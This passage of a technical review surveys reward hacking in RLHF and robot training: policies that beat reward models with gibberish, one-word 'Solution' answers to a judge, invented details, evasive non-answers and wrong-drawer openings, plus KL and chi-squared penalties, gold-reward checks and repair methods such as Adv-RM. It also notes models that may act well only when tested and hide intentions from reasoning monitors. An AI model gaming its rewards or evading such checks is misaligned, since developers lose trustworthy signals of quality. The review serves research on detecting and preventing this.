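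A limit of ten nats would allow a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 22,000 to occur in every conversation. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often. Their explanation is that a model trained to predict people can't rule out simple behaviour that it has never seen people produce, so it gives such behaviour more probability than people would. They prove a version of this for an idealised predictor. Their bound on the divergence needed to switch to a high-reward policy after a new kind of event depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the policy, and doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data. The idealised predictor is far from a real language model, and the reward in the experiment was poor by design. Still, 20 nats is a small limit, and the experiment contradicts the assumption that inhuman behaviour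 must require a large divergence from the base policy.

The same reasoning may apply to the gibberish strings, which repeat a few fragments many times. At $\beta = 0.05$, the weakest penalty that Stiennon and colleagues describe as ending 19 nats from the base policy, a lead of 26 points would offset the penalty for about 520 nats. Over 2,048 tokens, that is a quarter of a nat per token, so the base policy would have to assign each token a probability of about 77%. A language model might well do this after seeing the same fragment fifty times. Computing the strings' probabilities under an ordinary base policy would show whether it does, and takes only one pass through the model per string.

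Cohen and colleagues recommend limiting the total divergence rather than the divergence per token, because a longer answer spreads the divergence caused by switching behavior over more tokens. Their silent teacher needed at most 0.08 nats per token. The usual form of GRPO averages the penalty over the tokens of an answer, so it is vulnerable to this problem.

### When the errors depend on quality

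Independence is the weakest assumption in the reassuring half of the theory. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it, and they give an example in which light tails aren't enough. In the example, the true value follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores answers exactly right if their true value is below −1 or above 1, and adds normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 to the scores of those in between.

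Very high scores then come almost entirely from the noisy answers, because a large error is much more likely than an equally large value. The average value should tend to 1 as the threshold rises, not to 0 as the paper states, because the best of the noisy answers need a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold. The main point still holds, because the average value stops rising however hard one optimises.

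A small change to the example makes optimisation harmful. If the noisy answers are those with values between −2 and −1, the average value of the selected answers tends to −1, which is worse than choosing at random. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but the search selects bad answers because the reward model's errors are largest on them.

Dependence doesn't always cause trouble. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied values and errors that are jointly normal and may be correlated. For large $u$, their result amounts to

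$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U > u] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V,U)}{\mathrm{Var}(U)}\,u$$

So if the proxy reward is positively correlated with value on ordinary answers, more optimisation keeps helping. The second example combines an exponentially distributed value with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the value is smallest, and optimisation drives the value down to its minimum of zero. Surprisingly, the value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine how much harm optimisation does.

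Kwa and colleagues use dependence between error and quality to explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. They suggest that answers with large errors may also have features that people dislike. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed, and dependence fits the known flaws better than heavy tails do. Invented quotations and padded answers, for example, are both overrated and bad, and the base policy writes them often enough that a KL penalty hardly discourages them.

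### Penalties that charge more for rare answers

KL divergence uses the logarithm of how much likelier an answer has become, so it charges relatively little for an enormous increase in a very rare answer. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

For the heavy tail in the table, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.02 as the threshold rises from 100 to 10,000, while the chi-squared divergence rises from about 10,000 to a million. With a chi-squared penalty, the policy can therefore no longer get a high reward for a small penalty by giving rare, extreme answers.

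Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee that requires neither light tails nor independence. It relies on the correlation $\rho$ between proxy reward and true value under the base policy. If both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 there, then for answers to a single prompt the bound takes the form

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

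The square root is the most that the part of the proxy unrelated to value could have contributed to the gain in proxy reward. Suppose a policy raises the proxy reward by 1.5 standard deviations with a chi-squared divergence of 3. If the correlation is 0.9, the true value must have risen by at least 0.83 standard deviations, but at a correlation of 0.5 the guaranteed gain is zero.

The guarantee is conservative. For best-of-n with normally distributed rewards and a correlation of 0.9, it stops holding between 50 and 60 samples, although quality may keep rising well beyond that. In four settings, including RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared penalties often led to higher true reward than KL penalties, and that the results depended less on the exact strength of the penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) combines the two penalties and derives guarantees against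 overoptimisation from the chi-squared term.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the main follow-up to Kwa and colleagues' theory. It uses Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL at order 1 and a logarithm of chi-squared at order 2. It proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the proxy reward. This rules out policies with unlimited proxy reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the true value rises.

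They tested the idea by raising a reward model's scores to powers of up to 10, which preserves the ranking but creates extreme values. At the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and then levelled off. However, every run used $\beta = 1$, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher orders also imposed a stronger penalty. A fairer comparison would tune the strength separately for each order.

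Zhang, Li and colleagues repeated the gibberish search with penalties, again at $\beta = 1$, using answers of up to 512 tokens. With the KL penalty, the attacked reward model's score kept rising, while the score from an older reward model rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, both scores rose and levelled off. They take this as evidence that Rényi penalties reduce reward hacking.

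That conclusion is hard to accept. The token mapping turns everything the policy writes into gibberish, so a rising score from the second reward model can't mean that the answers improved. The penalty keeps the policy close to its original text before the mapping, but the mapping turns that text into gibberish too, so the experiment doesn't test whether a KL penalty would keep an ordinary policy from writing nonsense.

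For heavy-tailed errors, the post on catastrophic Goodhart recommends another option, which is to cap how many times likelier any answer can become than under the base policy. Best-of-n has such a cap, because it can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely. No practical number of samples would produce a string with a log-probability of −1,340. The cap doesn't protect against bad answers that the base policy produces once in a thousand attempts.

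### What the penalty does in training

When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the base policy. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping the run sooner. It also raised the proxy reward at each distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. The group warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

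A KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the base policy, can help or hurt depending on the reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary reward model performed much better with the penalty than without it. With a reward model designed to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, the policy did better without the penalty, even though it moved a long way from the base policy. So moving far from the base policy is harmful only if the reward model makes bad errors on the answers it reaches, and a penalty strong enough to avoid those errors may also keep the policy from better answers.

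The choice of reference policy matters too. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a fixed reference with one periodically reset to the current policy. Resetting the reference worked better than using a weaker penalty from the start or weakening it gradually during training. The paper attributes this to each new reference keeping the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable. If that is right, the penalty can do more than stop a run early.

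Some developers now train without the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large reasoning projects that removed it, one of which argued that a policy may need to move far from its starting point to reason well. At least one of them used rule-based rewards, which don't share a learned reward model's tendency to score strange text too highly. Dropping the penalty is riskier with a learned reward model because nothing else in the objective penalizes improbable text.

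## Do ordinary training runs reach such answers, and how is it noticed?

The searches that found the strangest high-scoring answers edited tokens directly or turned off the KL penalty, which removed limits that ordinary training keeps. The search that found the preference for triple spaces didn't train a policy. A flaw that only such methods can reach may never matter in practice.

Ordinary training against one of the attacked reward models lends this objection some support. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* trained two chat models with a KL penalty against the Llama-based Skywork model, on which gibberish had outscored GPT-5. It used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama chat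 model's length-corrected win rate rose from 22.9% to 28.4%. The smaller Qwen chat model's rose from 15.5% to 21.9%, although its answers also became 43% longer. Models that wrote gibberish would not have improved like this. But each run scored only about 51,000 answers, whereas the gibberish search needed about 256,000 before its scores began to climb steeply.

Flaws in readable text are another matter, and ordinary optimisation has reached several of them.

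### Where learned rewards are in use

Developers no longer rely on reward models alone. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes training on human preferences, on the verdicts of AI judges, and on the results of programs that run unit tests or check the final answer to a mathematics problem. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last training stage in three series of open models, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, uses checkable rewards and no reward model.

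Learned scores still matter wherever no program can tell whether the work is good. Programs that check answers by simple rules often fail to recognise a correct answer in an unusual form, and they can't grade open-ended answers. Some developers therefore give a judge model the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and use its yes-or-no verdict as the reward. In robotics, networks that score camera images of a robot at work increasingly replace hand-written rewards.

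### A judge that accepted "Solution"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) came across the main finding of *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* by accident, while training a policy on reasoning questions with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The run collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence surged. It had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct.

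The group then tested ten empty answers on a range of judges and five sets of questions. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the other six were openings like those above, including the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The table gives the share of these answers that each judge accepted, and the judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

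| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o, yet it accepted empty answers more than four times as often. It accepted the single word "Solution" as an answer to 90.9% of problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. A policy would have to solve more than 90% of those problems to get the same reward with real answers.

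A weak KL penalty would hardly discourage this. Suppose the base policy begins one answer in 100 with "Solution" and stops after that word in one of every 1,000 such cases. A policy that always does this has a KL divergence from the base policy of $\log 10^5$, or 11.5 nats. At $\beta = 0.005$, the penalty is 0.06, against a possible reward of 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, it would be 1.15, which is more than the reward.

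Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the average to 50.9% for the large Qwen judge but raised it to 40.4% for the small one. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked much better on mathematics. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the large judge's rate fell from 87.6% to zero, perhaps because a judge that sees the question solves it and then compares its own result with the reference. On open-ended questions, which the judge often needs to see, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

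Zhao and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong. It accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average, and its agreement with people matched GPT-4o's. The ten test strings weren't in its training data, but many resemble the sentences that were.

The reward model mentioned earlier that scored apologies highly led to a similar collapse because the policy kept exploiting the pattern. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes the case in two sentences, without giving the model, optimiser or KL setting, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not under what conditions.

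### Rising scores with no rise in quality

Wang, Du and colleagues studied runs that looked healthy compared with a collapse, which is easy to see. They trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters, built on Qwen and Llama, using RLOO and a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.005$. Each run had 600 steps and about 307,000 scored answers. The two proxy reward models, also built on Qwen and Llama, were equally accurate on held-out pairs.

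The group borrows the term "rent" from economics, where it can mean income gained without producing anything of value. Here it is proxy reward that the gold reward doesn't match. With both rewards in standard deviations, the unmatched share of the gain is

$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}$$

If the proxy reward rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.2, 40% of the proxy reward's rise is unmatched. At the end of the experiments, this unmatched share was between 41% and 66%. The gold reward rose, levelled off, and then fell by at most 0.1 standard deviations.

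Wang, Du and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing a larger decline, and a run with a fifth of the penalty did decline more. Even with the penalty, the policies ended 112 to 261 nats from where they started, far beyond the range of any practical best-of-n.

The group also asked 300 factual questions and 300 questions about studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist. Each cell in the last three columns gives the share before and after training:

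| Policy | Reward model | Unmatched share | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 41%, 35% | 10%, 10% | 83%, 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 35%, 30% | 21%, 10% | 95%, 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 41%, 21% | 10%, 67% | 83%, 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 35%, 2% | 21%, 98% | 95%, 30% |

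Neither reward model could distinguish true answers from false ones. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and the policies trained on it invented details almost every time. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent, and the policies trained on it typically explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. A developer who tested only for invented facts might have mistaken the Llama policies' behaviour for an improvement in honesty.

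The last row is the most worrying because that policy nearly stopped answering factual questions while its average gold reward on ordinary prompts stayed above its starting value. Few of those prompts resembled the test questions, so the average did not reflect the change.

Sycophancy, here the tendency to repeat a wrong answer that the user suggests, hardly changed. The proxy scored these answers much too high relative to the gold reward, but no higher than other answers to the same questions, so training did not favor them.

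The gold reward could miss some flaws because it was the average of two Skywork models with known weaknesses. Zhang, Huo and colleagues fooled both with gibberish, and Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that one of the models also rewards invented details. Independent judge models agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of pairs, and the test questions don't depend on it because another judge model labelled the answers. The proxies were small and trained on at most 20,000 pairs, so the unmatched shares may be lower with the reward models that large developers use.

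### Robots that open the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that can go unnoticed while the gold reward rises, even when the gold reward itself is sound. The task was for a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer, a reward model for robots, estimated the probability of success from eight camera frames of each attempt. The policy generated arm movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers, and the group trained it with PPO. The settings listed for the main runs include no KL penalty, but the group adjusted the learning rate at each update to bring the divergence closer to a target.

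| Training reward | Change in success | Change in wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, a second reward model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Actual completion of the task | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The policy initially succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The effect also appeared on a physical robot, where training on Robometer in simulation raised the wrong-drawer rate from 8.3% to 24.2% and the success rate from 10.8% to 17.5%.

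Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. A random success scored higher than a random failure 85% of the time. But five in six failures were attempts that achieved little, and Robometer beat those easily, at 91%. Against attempts that opened the wrong drawer, successes won only 54% of the time:

$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

To see which outcomes training will increase, Luo and colleagues start from the ideal policy under a KL penalty, with its $e^{r/\beta}$ reweighting. When the penalty is strong, the probability of a class of outcomes $c$ changes by a factor of about

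$$1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]}{\beta}$$

where the averages are over the starting policy's attempts. A class grows if it scores above average, even if successes score higher still. Here the averages were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for the wrong drawer and 0.32 overall, so both had to grow at the expense of attempts that achieved little.

The rule needs only a few hundred attempts from the untrained policy, each labeled with its outcome. It predicted the right direction in all of the group's nine studies, and the group made seven of those predictions before training. Training raised wrong-object failures from 20% to 69% in one block-stacking set-up that the rule flagged, and reduced them from 18% to zero in two that it didn't flag. Applying the rule to stacking also required judging which outcomes compete, because the policy was in effect choosing between two positions.

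A KL penalty did not prevent the failure in a smaller experiment, where the policy only chose among 24 fixed noise patterns. The experiment used GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.04. In one run, wrong-drawer attempts rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, and successes fell from 12 to 4. With 24 choices the divergence can't exceed $\log 24$, or 3.2 nats, so the penalty was never more than 0.13.

By the same rule, training can make a language model invent details and give evasive replies more often as soon as these score above average, but it can't reinforce gibberish that the model never writes.

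### Signs during a run

The most direct check is to compare the proxy reward with the gold reward. Wang, Du and colleagues scored 10% of their training samples with the gold models but did not use those scores in training. In one run, the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward did not match rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold reward had peaked at step 370, and almost all the proxy gain after that was unmatched. The recent slope of the gold reward is therefore a better warning than the unmatched share over the whole run.

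The drawer experiment shows that an average can hide a problem even when the gold reward is exact. Success rose throughout, and only a separate count of wrong-drawer attempts revealed the problem. For a chat model, the equivalent is a fixed set of test questions for each suspected failure, such as questions about things that don't exist.

Spot checks by people can catch failures that nobody has listed. If a flaw appears in a share $q$ of answers, a random sample of $m$ answers includes at least one example with probability $1-(1-q)^m$. For a sample of 50, that probability is 92% if the flaw affects 5% of answers, but only 39% if it affects 1%. The reader also has to recognise the flaw. An answer that consists of the word "Solution" is easy to notice, but an invented law looks much like a real one until someone checks it.

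Length and style are easy to track, but they don't always drift in the same direction. Answers shrank to under 30 tokens in the collapsed run and grew from 218 to 847 tokens for the Qwen policy trained on the Llama reward model. Wang, Du and colleagues estimated that at most half of the unmatched reward came from length and from features that simple rules can remove, such as formatting, disclaimers and lists of resources. Formatting also became more common in Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 when their developers trained them on preferences, and then stayed level during training on checkable rewards. That looks like the same pressure acting on released models, though people often like well-formatted answers.

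A sudden jump in KL divergence is worth investigating, since one accompanied the collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw. But a normal divergence doesn't rule out a problem, because in the drawer experiments, policies trained on Robometer ended about as far from the starting policy as those trained on rewards that caused no harm.

Changes inside the network might give a warning that doesn't depend on the answer's wording. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* tested this on 100 prompts. For each prompt, people sorted a policy's answers into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones. The team ran all the answers through Llama 3 8B and averaged its last-layer hidden states, the lists of numbers from which it predicts the next token. They compared answers by the cosine similarity of these averages, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The similarity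 averaged 0.67 between two exploitative answers, 0.75 between two normal ones and 0.45 between one of each.

The separation is clear, but people had already identified the bad answers. If those answers share an obvious pattern, such as an apology, a word search might separate them just as well. The paper doesn't report how often a detector built this way would raise a false alarm, or whether it would detect a kind of exploitation that nobody had already identified. Hidden states for the same text also change as the policy trains, so a detector would need regular updating.

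### How often to check against the gold reward

Training can also use gold checks. Wang, Du and colleagues tried this with the Qwen policy and the Qwen reward model. They picked answers at random, replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward for those answers, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated them by more than a set tolerance. When they checked fewer answers, they raised the penalty in proportion. Judge models from another family then compared the final policy's answers with the starting policy's.

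| Answers checked | Size of fine | Win rate over starting policy | Unmatched share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| All | – | 75.7% | −26% |

Frequent checks with small fines worked better than rare checks with large ones. Most of the improvement came from raising the share of answers checked from 2% to 5%, and the further gain at 20% was smaller than the variation between runs at 5%. Checking 2% may have done badly partly because the fines were so large that a few answers dominated each update. Checking 5% of answers without a fine gave 68.0%, so the fines contributed more to the improvement than the extra gold scores did.

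In the 2% row, the unmatched share halved, but the answers hardly improved. Once gold checks are part of the reward, the policy trains on them too, so anyone monitoring the run can no longer treat the gap between the two rewards as independent evidence of quality.

In a run of this size, 5% comes to about 15,000 checks. That takes little compute if the gold reward is another network, but it is a substantial labelling project if people provide the gold reward. The experiment covers one small policy and one reward model, so 5% is only a starting point for other runs.

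The group also tried checking only answers that a second reward model scored much lower than the first did. This gave a win rate of 73.1%, but the share of answers checked rose from the planned 5% to more than 8%, and the method was no more efficient per check than random selection.

### Stumbling on a flaw and reasoning about the grader

None of these failures requires a policy to know that it is being graded. The robot policy is the clearest case, because it turns camera images into arm movements and cannot reason about Robometer. Similarly, a policy that stops after "Solution" may have stopped there once by chance and received a reward.

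Wang, Du and colleagues looked for text addressed to the grader in 46,500 answers and found no real instance. When they used the second reward model to choose which answers to check, 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for a check, which could be a sign of evasion. However, the difference between this result and the one with random checks could be due to chance. Even if it is real, ordinary reinforcement would produce it, since only answers above the threshold risked a penalty.

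Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that training capable models on harmless-looking shortcuts may teach them to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this can generalise into deception and concealment. Their category of "evaluator-level" exploitation includes both deliberately manipulating a judge and merely using its blind spots. The model in the collapsed run used the judge's blind spots, but there is no evidence that it deliberately manipulated the judge.

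The distinction affects which checks will work. A policy that has found a flaw by chance will exploit it on test questions as readily as in training, so the signs above apply, but one that reasons about its grader might behave well whenever it recognises a test. Changing what the prompt says about the grading, while keeping the task the same, can help tell them apart. A habit learned through reinforcement should mostly persist, while a policy that works out what its grader rewards should adapt to the new description. Reading the policy's written reasoning may also help, as long as the reward doesn't depend on that reasoning. Wang, Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against a monitor of that reasoning led models to hide their intentions.

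## Can reward models be made harder to exploit?

Researchers can make a reward model harder to exploit, but nobody has shown that a repaired one withstands every kind of search. Some repairs retrain the reward model or edit it so that it relies less on features such as length. Others combine several reward models, or limit how much best-of-n can optimize the score. Repeating the search on the repaired model is a better test of the repair than checking for a higher benchmark score.

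### Training on answers that fooled the reward model

Bukharin and colleagues developed Adv-RM, which finds answers that a reward model overrates and adds them to its training data as rejected examples. To recognise bad answers without asking people, it uses a second reward model. An attack policy learns by reinforcement learning to score well on the first reward model, the target, and badly on the second. Its reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

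$$\begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_1$ is the target's score and $r_2$ is the second model's, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for an ordinary policy's answers to the prompt, and the constant $C$ makes missing the threshold worse than meeting it. With $\lambda = 10$, one of the values the group tried, an answer that scores +1 on the target and −3 on the second model earns 31, while one that scores +1 on both earns −9.

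The large $\lambda$ and the threshold were both essential. With equal weights, the success rate on the group's strictest test fell from 93% to 16%, probably because two reward models can give the same answer different scores that are both high. Without the threshold, the rate fell to zero.

The group first tried the attack in a synthetic setting. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the other two reward models were 8-billion-parameter proxies that differed only in the order of their training data. An attack succeeded if the target scored the attack answer above an ordinary one while the gold model scored it below. On the training prompts, Adv-RM succeeded 99.3% of the time. Overtraining, which optimised a policy against the target for three times as long as was useful, succeeded only 8.3% of the time. Its answers were often good apart from quirks such as heavy formatting. The strictest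 test also required a gold score about two standard deviations below average. Adv-RM passed it 92.9% of the time and overtraining 2.9%.

The group then attacked three leading reward models. Four people and two judge models compared the attack answers with ordinary ones:

| Target | Adv-RM success, people | Adv-RM success, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM success, Llama 405B | Overtraining success, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
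| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The paper's introduction reports a success rate of over 80% on these models, but the human count for the largest one was slightly below that. Each model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the larger Nemotron model to text without punctuation. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the smaller Nemotron model, so a developer who relied on it as a judge would have missed most of them.

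Adv-RM is based on the assumption that strong disagreement between reward models is a sign of a bad answer. In the synthetic setting, disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold reward on ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation on attack answers (−0.70). The attack keeps the target's score high, so a large disagreement on attack answers mostly means that the second model's score is low. The second model therefore often gave low scores to very bad answers that the target scored highly, even though the two models differed only in data order. On ordinary answers, though, a penalty for disagreement would mostly add noise.

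To repair the target, the group took about 1,000 attack answers as rejected examples and paired them with ordinary answers that the target scored above average. They added the pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and then repeated the process once. Nobody checked the new labels by hand. If the human results in the table carry over, people wouldn't share the labeled preference in up to a fifth of the pairs. Using many more attack answers made the final policy worse, which the group attributes to the lack of variety in those answers.

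After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one (three times, according to the introduction). The procedure takes three times as much computing, 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. In the synthetic setting, the best policy reached during training was only slightly better than before, so the repair mainly gives developers more room for error in deciding when to stop training. RewardBench accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so it wouldn't have revealed the difference.

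The group repaired only its own 8-billion-parameter reward models, not the three leading ones. Adv-RM also gets no reward for an answer that both reward models overrate, so such answers never enter the training data. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The repeated attack may therefore have failed because both models shared the remaining flaws.

### Averaging several reward models

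Shared flaws also limit ensembles, which score each answer with several reward models and combine the results. Suppose that each model's error on an answer is a shared part $b$ plus an independent part with standard deviation $s$. The average of $M$ models then has an error of

$$b \pm \frac{s}{\sqrt{M}}$$

If $b = 3$ and $s = 1$, the average score from five models is still about 3 points too high, give or take 0.45. The models' scores differ from each other by about one point, as they do on an answer with no shared error. A penalty for disagreement would therefore lower both answers' scores equally and leave the overrated one ahead. Similarly, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the ensemble grows, the optimised policy converges to the optimal policy for the models' average reward, including any bias they share.

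Eisenstein and colleagues grouped the reward models they had trained with different random seeds into ensembles of five. In some ensembles, each member had its own pretraining run. In others, the members shared one pretrained model and differed only in the seed for preference training. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the base policy 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Ensembles with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and those with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. Averaging the members' scores did about as well as more cautious rules, such as subtracting the standard deviation from the average.

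Ensembles also helped in reinforcement learning. The larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the policy was still gaining proxy reward, most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. Scores from a judge model that was not trained on the preference data showed more decline than the larger reward model's scores. The larger model was trained on the same data as the ensembles, so it probably shared some of their errors.

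Training against the ensemble still reinforced some undesirable patterns. In the preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training, about half of the assistant's answers were. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original post. When the reward measured only factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers, which makes mistakes less likely but the summaries less useful. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. The group's explanation is that reward models disagree noticeably near their training data but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from it.

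Separate pretraining is expensive, and using different base models may not be enough. When Zhang, Li and colleagues optimised gibberish against a Skywork reward model, an older reward model's score also rose for a while before falling.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) changed the training data so that spurious features, such as bold type, would no longer predict which answer wins. Their method doesn't require anyone to identify these features beforehand. For each prompt, they drew two other examples at random, which supplied four off-topic answers. Each of the prompt's own two answers counts as better than each off-topic one, which makes eight new pairs. The six possible pairs of off-topic answers count as ties. Bold type then appears in many losing answers, and the ties train the reward model not to score one off-topic answer above another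 because of it.

The full procedure produces 14 new pairs for every original one. The group took a random half of these new pairs and kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

The earlier example, in which a spurious feature wins 80 of 100 pairs and gets a weight of 1.39, shows how far this could reduce such a weight. Let the feature be bold type, and add 240 pairs, about the same proportion as in the experiment. In about half of these, only one answer uses bold type, and it wins as often as it loses. The weight becomes

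$$\ln\frac{80+60}{20+60} \approx 0.56$$

The filter may lower the weight further, because it favours pairs that the first reward model got wrong. But the original pairs remain in the training data and still favour bold type. The paper offers a proof that this training removes the feature's influence entirely, but that conclusion seems too strong. A network that can recognise off-topic answers could ignore bold type in the new pairs and still reward it in the original ones.

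The group trained both versions from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The win rates are against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2:

| | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| Accuracy on its difficult chat questions | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Accuracy on its reasoning questions | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Best-of-8 win rate, corrected for length | 36.9% | 47.7% |
| Best-of-64 win rate, corrected for length | 40.5% | 62.8% |
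| Best-of-64 win rate, uncorrected | 57.6% | 63.0% |
| Average length of best-of-64 answers | 2,992 characters | 1,770 characters |

Much of the improvement comes from shorter answers. The group also trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reinforcement learning loop and adjusts a policy directly on pairs of answers, in this case ranked by the reward model. The corrected win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model and 52.5% with RRM. ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from quality, already reached 48.3%. RRM can also address other features. When the group added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers, the RRM version was less likely to select answers with that opening.

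Reward models may learn little from off-topic answers because these are too easy. When Bukharin and colleagues used such answers to attack their target reward model, none succeeded. RRM was still a strong competitor in their reinforcement learning runs, though training was less stable than with Adv-RM. They suggest using the two together. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) builds on RRM by having a language model write altered answers, guided by an explicit model of which attributes should affect quality.

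RRM targets features whose effect doesn't depend on the prompt, but the effect of triple spaces does. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that they raised scores on prompts about conspiracy theories and lowered them on prompts about Python debugging.

### Editing a finished reward model

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for known biases and then tried to remove the biases without retraining the models. The five included both Skywork models that Zhang, Huo and colleagues had fooled with gibberish.

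Length bias had reversed in several newer models. The group generated three kinds of answers to school arithmetic problems: correct answers averaging 171 words, padded versions of them averaging 477, and wrong answers averaging 184. The oldest model barely distinguished short correct answers from wrong ones, but it usually scored the padded correct answers above the wrong ones. Several newer models were more likely to score the wrong answer higher when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and had apparently overcorrected.

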